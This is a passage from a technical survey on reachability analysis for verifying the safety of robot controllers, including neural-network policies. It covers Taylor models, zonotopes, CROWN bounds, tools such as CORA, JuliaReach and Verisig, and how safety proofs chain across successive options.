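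*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the step size on the unsafe set. The algorithm starts with a long step and halves it whenever the new piece fails the safety check. After four steps without a reduction, it doubles the step size. If the check fails even at the shortest step size, the usual fixed-step algorithm would also have failed using that size throughout. For a heat model with 200 state variables, the algorithm needed 28 steps, while a fixed step size would have required 20,000. It verified a model with 578 variables in 2.57 seconds, while two fixed-step algorithms took 123 and 688 seconds.

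This speed has a drawback for options because, as Bjørn and colleagues acknowledge, the results cannot be reused if the safety property changes. The algorithm makes pieces large wherever the current unsafe set permits it, so a new crate can overlap a piece even if the robot never comes near the crate. To keep an option's tube and test it against new obstacles, a planner needs steps short enough to give a chosen accuracy everywhere.

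### Nonlinear motion: guessing and checking

The benchmark robot's $x$-coordinate changes at a rate equal to its speed times the cosine of its heading. This equation is nonlinear, so no matrix exponential describes the motion. Algorithms for nonlinear systems usually guess an enclosure for one step and then prove that the guess was large enough.

Suppose drag slows a coasting robot so that its speed $v$ satisfies $\dot v = -v^2$. The robot starts with a speed between 0.9 and 1.1, and we want to enclose its speed over the next 0.1 seconds. We guess that the speed stays in $[0.7, 1.1]$. Within this range, the robot decelerates at a rate between 0.49 and 1.21, so it loses at most 0.121 over the 0.1 seconds. The speed therefore stays in $[0.779, 1.1]$, which lies inside the guess. The argument is not circular, because the deceleration bounds apply as long as the speed has not left the guessed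 range, and they keep it from reaching the lower edge during the 0.1 seconds.

This kind of check can fail if the step is too long. If the robot accelerated instead, with $\dot v = +v^2$, it would go from speed 1 to infinite speed in one second, so no guess could cover a longer step. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020) derives a step length below which a rough enclosure is certain to exist.

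The rough enclosure is valid but wide. With the same bounds on deceleration, the speed after 0.1 seconds lies in $[0.779, 1.051]$, a range of width 0.272. The true range is $[0.826, 0.991]$, with width 0.165. It is narrower than the starting range because a fast robot loses speed more quickly than a slow one. The box method does not account for this, since it combines the lowest start speed with the strongest deceleration, although only the fastest robot decelerates that strongly.

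### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* avoids the problem by keeping the start state as a symbol. It consists of a polynomial in time and the start state, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For the coasting robot, one step works as follows:

1. The algorithm expands the solution in powers of time. Up to the second power, this gives $p(t,v_0) = v_0 - v_0^2 t + v_0^3 t^2$ for a robot with start speed $v_0$.
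2. It guesses a remainder $[-r, r]$. Together, the polynomial and the remainder describe a band around $p$ for every start speed.
3. It checks that a certain integral maps every function in the band back into the band. If the check fails, the algorithm widens the remainder or shortens the step.
4. It evaluates the result at the end of the step to obtain End, and over the whole step to obtain Tube.

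The integral in the third step is the *Picard operator*. It takes a candidate function $\varphi$ for the speed and returns

$$v_0 + \int_0^t -\varphi(s)^2\, ds,$$

the start speed plus all the change that would accumulate if $\varphi$ were correct. For the true solution the output equals the input, because the true speed *is* the start speed plus the accumulated change. If the operator maps the whole band into itself, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the band contains a function with this property. Each start speed has only one solution, so that function is the true one.

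We can carry out the check by hand. The operator's output for $p$ itself differs from $p$ by at most $v_0^4 t^3$, which is below 0.00147 for all permitted speeds and times. If a function in the band differs from $p$ by up to $r$, the output can shift by a further $0.1(2.2\,r + r^2)$, where 0.1 is the length of the step and 2.2 is twice the highest speed. The remainder is large enough if

$$0.00147 + 0.22\,r + 0.1\,r^2 \le r.$$

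The check fails for $r = 0.001$, where the left side is about 0.0017, and succeeds for $r = 0.002$, where it is about 0.0019. The Taylor model then gives an End of $[0.824, 0.995]$ at $t = 0.1$, slightly wider than the true range, and a Tube of $[0.824, 1.102]$ over the whole step. Schilling and colleagues obtain their two sets for the drone in the same way, with a polynomial and a remainder for each of its six state variables. A neural network can replace their decision tree, but the control value then depends on the start state, so the polynomial has to include this dependence.

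The polynomial must be accurate over the whole set of start states, and a Taylor expansion may not be. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) demonstrates this with the function $1/(1+25x^2)$. The function is smooth for all real $x$ but becomes infinite at $\pm 0.2i$, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for $x$ between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. On the interval $[-1,1]$, an enclosure based on a degree-10 Taylor polynomial was 30 million times wider than necessary, and higher degrees made it worse. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval instead of expanding from its centre, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as necessary.

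This matters for learned controllers because the sigmoid functions in many neural networks have the same kind of hidden singularity. Yet according to Xie and Alanwar, every tool that entered the nonlinear category of the annual verification competition in the last five years uses Taylor expansions. Their own proofs are for a discrete-time model. To cover continuous motion, they would also need a bound on the discrete model's error and an enclosure of the states visited within each step.

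Nonlinear models also take several orders of magnitude more computing time than linear models of similar size, according to *Scalable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Potomkin, 2024).

### Shapes for storing the sets

An algorithm has to store each piece of the tube, and a simple representation can lose much of the information the calculation produced. A *box* is a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. It takes little memory and is easy to compare with an obstacle, but it does not record how the coordinates are related. If the system rotates the square $[-1,1]^2$ by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the result has twice the square's area.

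A *zonotope* keeps linear relationships. It has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, its *generators*, and contains all points

$$c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \cdots + \alpha_p g_p \quad \text{with every } \alpha_i \in [-1,1].$$

To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, the algorithm multiplies the centre and each generator by that matrix. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the lists of generators. Both operations are exact, which suits the recurrence for linear systems. For the straight option in the running example, the first piece is a hexagon with centre $(2.95, 2.95)$ and generators $(0.1, 0)$, $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0.05, 0.05)$. The last generator represents the diagonal movement, and the others represent the start square.

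The hull of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and the hull of a large set and a small one generally isn't. The algorithm therefore encloses the hull in a larger zonotope. Each addition also lengthens the list of generators, so the algorithm eventually replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators.

Le Guernic and Girard describe a convex set by its *support function* instead of committing to a particular shape. For each direction $\ell$, this function gives the largest value of $\ell \cdot x$ in the set, which measures how far the set extends that way. The support function of the convex hull of two sets is the larger of their two values in each direction, so the hull operation is exact. If safety means staying below a maximum temperature, checking one direction is enough. An obstacle in the middle of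 a map is harder, because the planner has to find a direction that separates it from each piece of the tube. A new obstacle, such as a crate, may require evaluating new directions.

Convex shapes approximate curved sets poorly. Any convex set that contains the arc of points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ must also contain the region between the arc and the line joining its ends, although the arc itself has no area. A *polynomial zonotope* represents the arc exactly because it allows powers and products of the factors $\alpha_i$. Xie and Alanwar explain that polynomial zonotopes also stay exact under polynomial dynamics, whereas functions such as the sigmoid require an additional error term. Time can be one of the factors, and *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) uses this to enclose five seconds of a linear system's motion in a single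 set.

The extra detail makes comparisons difficult. Schilling and colleagues found it hard to test whether one Taylor model lies inside another, so they run such tests only when they have boxes. The same difficulty arises when a planner checks the hand-over condition. The planner can first enclose End in a box, and it needs the detailed shape only if the box does not fit into the permitted cells.

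### Widening the obstacles instead

An alternative is to keep the sets at the sampling instants and enlarge the obstacles. This approach comes from *symbolic control*, the field that computes controllers from finite models of grid cells.

Suppose the robot never moves faster than $v_{\max}$ and the planner knows its possible positions every $\tau$ seconds. Every moment is within $\tau/2$ of a sample, so the robot is never farther than

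$$m = \frac{v_{\max}\,\tau}{2}$$

from a sampled position. If the planner widens every obstacle by $m$ and no sampled set touches a widened obstacle, the robot cannot enter an original obstacle between samples. On the detour, with a speed of 1 unit per second and samples every 0.2 seconds, the margin is 0.1. The thin fence then fills the strip from 2.78 to 3.02, so the check detects it.

This method takes little computation when there is plenty of open space. Sampling every 1.5 seconds requires a margin of 0.75, and the detour stays at least 0.9 from the obstacle, so five squares, at 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 seconds, are enough to prove the whole route safe. For the time between samples, the planner needs only a limit on speed, not a hull or a Taylor model. That limit may follow directly from the robot's motors. If it does not, it needs a separate proof that covers the motion between samples,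 for instance by the box check.

In narrow spaces the margin is too coarse, because it allows for movement in every direction. Suppose the robot drives parallel to the walls of a corridor 0.3 wide. The detour's tube is 0.2 wide, so it fits. With a margin of 0.1 on each side, the robot needs a corridor more than 0.4 wide, even though its movement between samples brings it no closer to either wall.

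Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap (2026), in *Scalable and Approximation-Free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler–Lagrange Systems*, describe the same drawback in a related method. They plan for a simplified virtual robot and design a controller that keeps the real one within a fixed radius of it at all times. The planner widens unsafe sets and shrinks goals by this radius. If a pendulum has to stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the radius is 0.018, the virtual pendulum has to stay within 0.182. They note that a large radius can make the task infeasible in a cluttered environment. The radius bounds the distance between the two robots, not the movement between samples, so a longer sampling period does not increase it. Yu and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems*, also bound the distance between the real and the abstract trajectory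 at every instant. Both methods need a controller that can keep the real system close enough.

The movement margin, by contrast, grows in proportion to the sampling period. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) combines models whose periods are $\tau$, $2\tau$ and $4\tau$, and the margin would double from each to the next. If the six-second detour is treated as a single step, with sets only at the start and the end, the margin is $1 \times 6 / 2 = 3$ units. Every point of the start square and of End is within 1.6 units of the obstacle, so the widened obstacle covers both squares and the detour fails the check. Driving more slowly does not help, because even the straight path between the squares, which is the shortest, requires a speed of about 0.71 units per second and therefore a margin of 2.1 units. The detour is certain to pass only once the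 sampling period falls below 1.8 seconds, so the planner has to compute where the robot is partway through the option.

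## Putting the learned policy inside the tube computation

A learned policy chooses its control from the current state, so a set of possible states leads to a set of possible controls, and the tube has to account for all of them. Most digital controllers use *sample-and-hold*, reading the state at fixed instants and holding their output constant in between. The benchmark robot from the navigation task works this way. Every 0.2 seconds, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons reads the robot's position, heading and speed and returns two numbers between $-1$ and 1, which set how fast the heading and the speed change.

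Much of the work on verifying learned policies examines one decision at a time, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls *step-wise* verification. A typical check proves that the network does not choose "forward" for any sensor reading close to a given one that shows an obstacle straight ahead. Nearly all the formal methods in the survey's table are step-wise. A tube needs more, because each decision changes the states in which the policy makes the next one. As Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up over a long run.

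### One control period at a time

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set out the whole computation as a loop. Let $R$ contain every state that the system can be in at the start of a control period. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It computes a set $Y$ that contains the network's output for every state in $R$.
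2. It combines $R$ and $Y$ into a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and a control.
3. It treats the control as extra state variables whose rate of change is zero, and encloses the motion of this larger system over the period. This gives a flowpipe for the whole period and a set for its last instant.
4. It drops the control variables, adds the flowpipe to the tube and uses the set for the last instant as the new $R$.

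Step 3 can use any of the enclosure methods for nonlinear motion because the control is now a constant part of the state. The flowpipes together form Tube. If the option always runs for six seconds, the last $R$ is End. The benchmark robot has four state variables and two controls, so the larger system has six variables. A six-second option takes 30 rounds.

The loop is sound for the same reason that a chain of options is. If the real state is in $R$ when a period begins, then the real control is in $Y$. The flowpipe therefore contains the real motion, and the next $R$ contains the real state at the end of the period.

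The function that the algorithm encloses in step 1 must include every operation between the state and the motors. In one competition benchmark, for instance, the controls are the network's outputs minus 20. The loop also leaves out the time the network takes to compute its output. If a real network needs 0.05 seconds, the robot keeps applying the previous control during that time, which the tube must also cover.

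### Keeping each control with its state

The way the algorithm forms pairs in step 2 has a large effect on the width of the tube. Suppose a robot moves along a line with velocity $u$, the policy computes $u = -x$, and each control lasts half a second. The next position is

$$x^+ = x + 0.5u.$$

The robot starts somewhere in $[1,2]$, so the control lies in $[-2,-1]$. If the algorithm stores these two intervals separately, it computes $1 - 1 = 0$ as the lowest next position and $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ as the highest. Repeating the calculation from $[0,1.5]$ gives $[-0.75,1.5]$. But each period halves the position, so the true sets are $[0.5,1]$ and $[0.25,0.5]$. The computed width grows by half each period and is almost 58 after ten periods, when the true width is below 0.001.

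The error comes from combining $x = 1$ with $u = -2$, a control that the policy gives only at $x = 2$. The state-control pairs that can occur form a diagonal line, but the algorithm uses the whole square around it. Better bounds on the network would not help, since $[-2,-1]$ is already the exact set of controls.

The remedy is to describe the state and the control with the same symbol. Let $x = 1.5 + 0.5a$ with $a$ between $-1$ and 1. Then $u = -1.5 - 0.5a$ and

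$$x^+ = 0.75 + 0.25a,$$

which is exactly $[0.5,1]$. The next period gives $0.375 + 0.125a$, or $[0.25,0.5]$. The symbol $a$ identifies the start state, so the state and the control cannot vary independently. A real network is not linear, however, and the tools differ mainly in how they express its output in symbols that the state also uses.

### Linear bounds on a network

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, define a *linear relaxation* of a function $h$ on a box as two linear functions that enclose it:

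$$A_\ell x + b_\ell \;\le\; h(x) \;\le\; A_u x + b_u \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

The CROWN algorithm computes such bounds for a whole network. The bounds are functions of the input, so they keep part of the link between state and control that a plain interval loses.

A single neuron shows how this works. The common ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is its input. Suppose the policy brakes only beyond position 1.5, with $u = -2\max(0,\, x-1.5)$. Half a second later the robot is at

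$$x^+ = x - \max(0,\, x-1.5).$$

Positions up to 1.5 stay the same and higher ones move to 1.5, so the true next set for $x$ in $[1,2]$ is $[1,1.5]$. If we track $x$ and the neuron's output as separate intervals, the output lies in $[0,0.5]$ and the computed next set is $[0.5,2]$.

For the linear bounds, let $z = x - 1.5$, which lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$. The straight line through the two ends of the ReLU curve, $0.5z + 0.25$, is an upper bound. For a lower bound, any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. Because $x^+$ *subtracts* the neuron's output, its lower bound uses the upper line:

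$$x^+ \ge x - 0.5(x-1.5) - 0.25 = 0.5x + 0.5 \ge 1.$$

The upper bound on $x^+$ uses the lower line. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is $x - (x - 1.5) = 1.5$, so the computed set is exact. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is only $x^+ \le x \le 2$. Both slopes are sound, so an algorithm can search for the slope that gives the tightest result. Kochdumper and colleagues mention a version of CROWN that does this by gradient descent.

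In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of that neuron's coefficient. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain. To turn the resulting lower bound into a number, it uses the smallest value of each input with a positive coefficient and the largest value of each input with a negative one. CROWN needs a range of $z$ for every neuron before this backward pass, because the lines depend on that range and a wider range makes them looser.

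The tool α,β-CROWN accepts any function composed of supported elementary operations, so Li and colleagues can apply it to the policy and the dynamics together, as in the calculation of $x^+$ above. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the resulting bounds enclose the next states directly. In their introductory example, they store these bounds as a box, which loses the relations between the state variables before the next step.

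### Combining linear bounds with Taylor models

A Taylor model expresses the state in terms of the start state. If CROWN's upper and lower bounds are parallel, substituting the Taylor model into them gives the control in the same form. The flowpipe algorithm can then enclose the motion while preserving the control's dependence on the state.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, make this correspondence explicit in their tool DiffReach. They force CROWN to use the same slope above and below, because two parallel bounds are equivalent to a linear Taylor model. In the braking example, both lines must then have slope 0.5 if the upper one stays as it was. With $x = 1.5 + 0.5a$, the neuron's output is $0.125 + 0.25a$ with an error of up to 0.125, and the next position is

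$$x^+ = 1.375 + 0.25a + e, \qquad e \in [-0.125,\, 0.125].$$

This is the set $[1,1.75]$. It is wider than the $[1,1.5]$ that free slopes give, but it still contains the symbol $a$, which the computation can use in the next control period.

An alternative is to pass the Taylor model through the network layer by layer. According to Shen and Chou, linear Taylor models accumulate error because the algorithm chooses each layer's approximation without regard to the layers after it. Higher-order models can be tighter but require a lot of computation in large networks.

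CROWN-Reach, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, also combines CROWN with Taylor models, but published descriptions differ on how. In the report by Sasaki and colleagues, the tool's developers write that it combines the linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically. Shen and Chou write that earlier tools of this kind, including CROWN-Reach, typically convert the Taylor model to intervals before applying CROWN. The two descriptions may refer to different stages, because CROWN needs a box as its input region but a tool can still substitute the Taylor model into the bounds that CROWN returns.

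Even then, the box can loosen the bounds. Suppose two state variables $x$ and $y$ are always equal and lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$, and the policy computes $\max(0,\, x-y)$, which is always 0. The box around the states also contains the point $x = 1$, $y = -1$, so CROWN uses a range of $[-2,2]$ for $x - y$ and gets an upper bound of $0.5(x-y) + 1$. Setting $x = y$ afterwards leaves an upper bound of 1 instead of 0. DiffReach avoids this by placing the formula for the state in front of the network, so that CROWN's inputs are the formula's symbols, which range over a box by definition. With $x = a$ and $y = a$, the neuron's input is $a - a = 0$ and the bound is exact.

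### Curved approximations in CORA

CORA, another competition tool, uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the motion. Kochdumper and colleagues describe an algorithm that goes forward through the network. For each neuron, it finds the range of the input, replaces the neuron with a quadratic function over that range, and adds an interval that covers the difference between the two. A ReLU neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation.

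For the braking policy, their formula for ReLU neurons gives $0.5(z+0.5)^2$. The true output is at most 0.125 below this, so the error interval is half as wide as the band between the two parallel lines. The computed next set is $[1,1.625]$. The parallel lines give $[1,1.75]$, and the exact set is $[1,1.5]$.

The state and the control are now polynomials in the same factors $\alpha_i$, and the algorithm keeps these factors shared when it pairs the two in step 2 of the loop. The standard way to combine two polynomial zonotopes would give each its own factors, which would bring back the interval problem. Only the approximation errors get new factors, because their relation to the state is unknown.

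Sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent neurons have smooth S-shaped curves. For these, Kochdumper and colleagues fit the quadratic to ten sample points and then bound the error between those points. They evaluate the error on a fine grid and use a bound on its slope to limit how much it can change between neighboring grid points.

The added precision makes the representation larger. Squaring a polynomial creates a term for every pair of its terms, so ten generators with shared factors become 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two, unless the algorithm merges or removes some. CORA therefore simplifies the sets along the way, or uses linear approximations in the later layers of a deep network. In one experiment, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations for only the first two layers of networks with six hidden layers.

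### Converting between representations in JuliaReach

A simpler design runs one existing tool for the network and another for the motion, and passes sets between them. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, explain why the results are often too wide to use. The two tools store sets differently, so the design must convert them twice in every control period, and each conversion discards relations between variables.

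Their method, which JuliaReach uses, keeps zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion but improves the conversion between them. To turn a Taylor model into a zonotope, it copies the linear part exactly and encloses the rest in a box. For example, in the polynomial $0.6x_1^2 - 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 1.7$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,1]$, the coefficients $-0.5$ and $0.4$ become entries of generators. The square term lies between 0 and 0.6, so it shifts the centre from 1.7 to 2 and adds a box of radius 0.3. A zonotope made of a linear part plus a box also converts back exactly, with the box as the remainder of the new Taylor model.

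When the algorithm converts the network's output back to a Taylor model, it replaces only the control variables. The state keeps its Taylor model from the end of the previous period, including all the nonlinear terms, so the relations between position, heading and speed are preserved. The set passed to the network loses some of this information, because the algorithm first replaces every nonlinear term with a box. Kochdumper and colleagues identify this step as the main source of lost dependencies in JuliaReach. Still, changing the interface was enough for Schilling and colleagues to analyse every problem in that year's competition set, which no tool had done before.

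### Verisig's earlier approach

Verisig, a tool from 2019, avoided the exchange by turning the network itself into a moving system. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ makes this possible. For a fixed input $z$, let $y(s) = \sigma(sz)$ as an artificial time $s$ runs from 0 to 1. Then

$$\dot y = z\,y\,(1-y), \qquad y(0) = 0.5, \qquad y(1) = \sigma(z).$$

Solving this equation over one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output. Verisig combined such equations into a *hybrid automaton*, a system that alternates between continuous motion and instantaneous switches. The automaton runs through the network's layers in order, then through the robot's real motion. Flow\*, an existing tool for Taylor models, could analyse the network and robot together and preserve the relations between state and control.

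Each neuron in a layer adds a variable to the automaton, so wide layers take more computation. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies a similar equation, but ReLU does not, since its slope jumps at zero. Kochdumper and colleagues compare published computation times for a controller with three layers of 20 sigmoid neurons. Verisig took 136 seconds, and their method took one second. Verisig 2.0 replaces the automaton with Taylor models that approximate the neurons.

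### Policies with memory

So far the control has depended only on the current state. A *recurrent* network also keeps internal numbers, its *hidden state*, from one step to the next. A tube computation must account for them because position alone may not determine the control. In the running example's detour, suppose the policy counts its steps, drives left for the first 15 and then drives down. A robot that started at $x = 2.9$ reaches $x = 0.1$ after 14 steps and keeps going left, while one that started at $x = 3.1$ reaches the same position after 15 steps and turns down.

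If the algorithm ignores the counter, a sound computation has to allow both movements everywhere along the top route. The tube then includes robots that turn down at $x = 1.5$ and drive into the obstacle, so the detour fails the check. Including the hidden state in $R$ and propagating it along with the position solves this. For an option, $R$ must also contain every hidden state the policy can start with. If the controller resets the memory at the start of each option, there is only one such state. If the memory carries over from the previous option, the start set must include a range of hidden states.

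Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute sets of this kind for ReLU networks. A recurrent layer receives its own output from the previous step and the current output of the layer below. Their algorithm pairs these two vectors so that both always come from the same start state. Pairing every possible value of one with every possible value of the other would repeat the error of the interval example inside the network.

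They store the sets as *hybrid zonotopes*, which are zonotopes in which some factors can only be $-1$ or 1 and linear equations connect the factors. Each choice of values for the two-valued factors selects one convex piece, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent a union of pieces. It can therefore represent a ReLU neuron exactly, with one piece for the flat part of its curve and one for the sloping part. Each neuron whose input can have either sign adds one two-valued factor, four other generators and three equations.

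To limit this growth, a user can set a maximum number of two-valued factors. The algorithm then replaces the exact form of some neurons with the triangle between the ReLU curve and its upper line. If a neuron's input ranges from $l$ to $u$, this triangle has area $-lu/2$. The algorithm keeps the exact form for the neurons with the largest triangles, since approximating them would probably add the most excess.

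Zhang and Xu test the method on two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units imitates the carts, and another with eight imitates their controller. By the fifth step, nine neurons can have inputs of either sign, so the exact set can have up to $2^9 = 512$ pieces. When only two neurons are treated exactly, the sets are larger and contain the exact ones. Zhang and Xu prove their results for the network that imitates the carts, in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the sets are not a tube for the real carts.

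### Why the execution model has to match

Some tools do not model sample-and-hold. immrax, the fourth tool in the 2026 competition, supports only *continuous feedback*, in which the network reacts to the state at every instant. This difference changes the result on one benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues. A pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright and has to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds until 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller meets this requirement when the network sets the torque every 0.05 seconds. Under continuous feedback, the same network fails. immrax's developers also simulated a run that had not reached the permitted range after 0.5 seconds, so the failure is not caused by a loose tube.

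Both results can be correct because they concern different systems. For example, if the robot on a line follows $u = -x$ continuously, its position after half a second is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ times the original, so a start in $[1,2]$ leads to $[0.607, 1.213]$. If it holds its first control for half a second, it ends in $[0.5,1]$, because its speed does not drop as it approaches zero. A requirement to be below 1.1 by then holds for the sampled controller but fails for the continuous one.

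A longer control period reverses the advantage. If the robot holds each control for 2.5 seconds, every period multiplies its position by $-1.5$, so it swings farther and farther from zero, whereas under continuous feedback it would settle at zero.

A tube for the wrong execution model can therefore be unsound, even if it is exact for the system it describes. For the first half second, the exact tube under continuous feedback is $[0.607,2]$, but the sampled robot also visits positions between 0.5 and 0.607. A check using this tube would miss an obstacle placed there. For the same reason, immrax's proof for one of the two navigation controllers does not show that a robot with a 0.2-second control period is safe. The other three tools proved the safety of that robot separately.

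One can transfer a continuous-feedback proof to a sampled controller by treating the outdated control as a disturbance. During the first half second, the robot on the line moves at most 1 unit, so its held control differs from $-x$ by at most 1. The tube must then cover $\dot x = -x + w$ for every disturbance $w$ between $-1$ and 1. After half a second, the computed set is $[0.213, 1.607]$, which contains the sampled robot's true set $[0.5,1]$ but is almost three times as wide.

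## When an option stops and how the next one takes over

If an option always runs for six seconds, the last set in the tube computation is its End. Most options stop on an event instead, such as reaching a doorway. Some start states lead to the doorway sooner than others, so at a given moment some possible runs may be over while others continue.

The termination condition $\beta$ gives a probability for each state, but a safety proof only needs to know whether that probability is 0, 1 or something in between. Let $\mathrm{May}$ be the set of states with $\beta > 0$, where the option can stop, and $\mathrm{Must}$ the set with $\beta = 1$, where it always stops. Let $R_k$ contain every state that the system can be in at the $k$-th termination check if the option is still running. At each check, the algorithm does the following:

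1. It adds $R_k \cap \mathrm{May}$ to End.
2. It removes the states in $\mathrm{Must}$ from $R_k$, which leaves the part that may continue.
3. If nothing is left, the computation is complete. Otherwise, it encloses the motion up to the next check, adds this flowpipe to Tube and uses the set for the last instant as $R_{k+1}$.

Every run that stops at the $k$-th check stops in a state collected in step 1, and every run that continues is in the set that remains after step 2. The proof still holds if these sets are larger than necessary. In step 2, subtracting one set from another can leave a shape that the algorithm cannot store, such as a box with a corner missing. The algorithm may then keep a larger set that contains this shape, or even all of $R_k$.

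### A car that stops at a line

A car starts with its position $x$ in $[0, 0.2]$ and drives at a constant speed between 1 and 1.2 units per second. The option ends at the first half-second check that finds $x \ge 3$. Nothing can end in the first two seconds, when even the fastest car has only reached 2.6. The remaining checks give these sets, where a round bracket excludes the endpoint:

| Time | Possible positions while running | Added to End | May continue |
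|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | $[2, 2.6]$ | nothing | $[2, 2.6]$ |
| 2.5 s | $[2.5, 3.2]$ | $[3, 3.2]$ | $[2.5, 3)$ |
| 3 s | $[3, 3.6)$ | $[3, 3.6)$ | nothing |

A car still running after 2.5 seconds has not reached position 3, and it covers at most 0.6 units before the next check at 3 seconds. By then even the slowest car, starting from 0, has reached exactly 3. End is therefore $[3, 3.6)$ and the tube is $[0, 3.6)$. No state is left to continue, so the computation also proves that the option always stops within three seconds.

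If the algorithm did not remove the stopped cars after 2.5 seconds, it would compute $[3, 3.8]$ for the last check. The extra positions belong to fast cars that had already stopped.

More frequent checks make End smaller. With a check every quarter of a second, the car overshoots the line by less than 0.3, so End shrinks to $[3, 3.3)$. If the option could end the moment the car crosses the line, the end position would be exactly 3, but the end time could be anything from 2.33 to 3 seconds.

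### Having to stop and being allowed to stop

In this example, $\mathrm{May}$ and $\mathrm{Must}$ are the same set, because the option ends as soon as a check finds the car past the line. Ivanov and colleagues call such transitions *urgent* and use them for their race car. Sibai, Li and Mitra (2021) do not require an immediate switch in *SceneChecker*, a tool that verifies vehicles following long plans from waypoint to waypoint. A rectangle surrounds each waypoint, and the vehicle may switch to the next segment anywhere inside it.

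Suppose the car *may* stop at any check with $x \ge 3$ but doesn't have to. After 2.5 seconds, the positions in $[3, 3.2]$ go into End and also continue. After 3 seconds every car may stop but none must, so the loop never finishes without a time limit. With a limit of 3.5 seconds, End is $[3, 4.4]$ instead of $[3, 3.6)$. This set is larger, but the proof now covers every stopping rule that stays within the permission, so an engineer can change the rule later without computing a new tube. Treating a permission as an obligation is dangerous because the model then leaves out the cars that drive on.

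A time limit is also necessary when nobody can prove that the option stops. If the car may stall, its speed lies in $[0, 1.2]$ and a stalled car never reaches the line. With a limit of 4 seconds, the option can end at any position in $[0, 3)$, so End grows to $[0, 3.6)$. The next option would have to be safe from all of these positions. Storing two end sets, $[3, 3.6)$ for arrival and $[0, 3)$ for a timeout, lets the plan assign a different option to each, because the controller can detect which of the two happened.

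Sibai and colleagues give every segment a maximum duration, and their definition of a run includes no time beyond it. The analysis stops following a vehicle that has not entered the rectangle by then, so a "safe" result does not establish that the vehicle completes its plan. Ivanov and colleagues use a time limit to prove completion. Their verification tool, Verisig, can only prove safety properties, so they count failure to reach the exit region by a fixed time $T_{\max}$ as a violation.

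### Fitting the end of one option into the start of the next

Let $\mathrm{Start}(o)$ be a set of states from which a tube computation has proved option $o$ safe. Option $o_2$ may follow option $o_1$ if

$$\mathrm{End}(o_1) \subseteq \mathrm{Start}(o_2).$$

Roboticists often picture the hand-over condition for a pair of options with funnels. The wide mouth of each funnel is the option's set of start states, and the outlet is its set of possible end states. The first option can hand over to the second if the outlet of the first funnel lies inside the mouth of the second.

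End must lie entirely inside the set of states from which the next option is known to be safe. If that set is $[3, 3.5]$, the car in the example cannot use the next option, because it may end at 3.55. With checks every quarter of a second, End is $[3, 3.3)$ and the hand-over works. The containment must also hold for the other state variables, including speed, heading and the hidden state of a recurrent network. If both sets are convex polytopes, the test takes little computation, because it only has to check that every corner of End lies in the next option's safe set.

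The second option's tube can start from End exactly as computed. It then covers no start states outside End, but errors build up along the chain. Suppose a car drives down a corridor in equal stretches and can drift sideways by up to 0.05 units in each. If it starts within 0.1 units of the middle, it can be 0.5 units away after eight stretches, and in a long enough corridor it could hit the wall. A plan with a hundred options may also need a hundred tube computations.

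The alternative is to choose a fixed *entry region*, compute the tube from the whole region and prove that End fits into the entry region of the next option. Each computation then starts from a fixed region, so nothing accumulates. Whether this is possible depends on the controller. No entry region works for the drifting car, because a region that extends $w$ to each side of the middle leads to an End that extends $w + 0.05$. If the controller halves the sideways error in each stretch, End extends only $w/2 + 0.05$, which fits when $w$ is at least 0.1. The region must also leave room for the excess in the computed tube, so if that excess is 0.02 on each side, $w$ must be at least 0.14.

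Resetting can make an option fail the check even when it is safe when started from every state the car can occupy at that point in the plan, because the entry region may contain other states.

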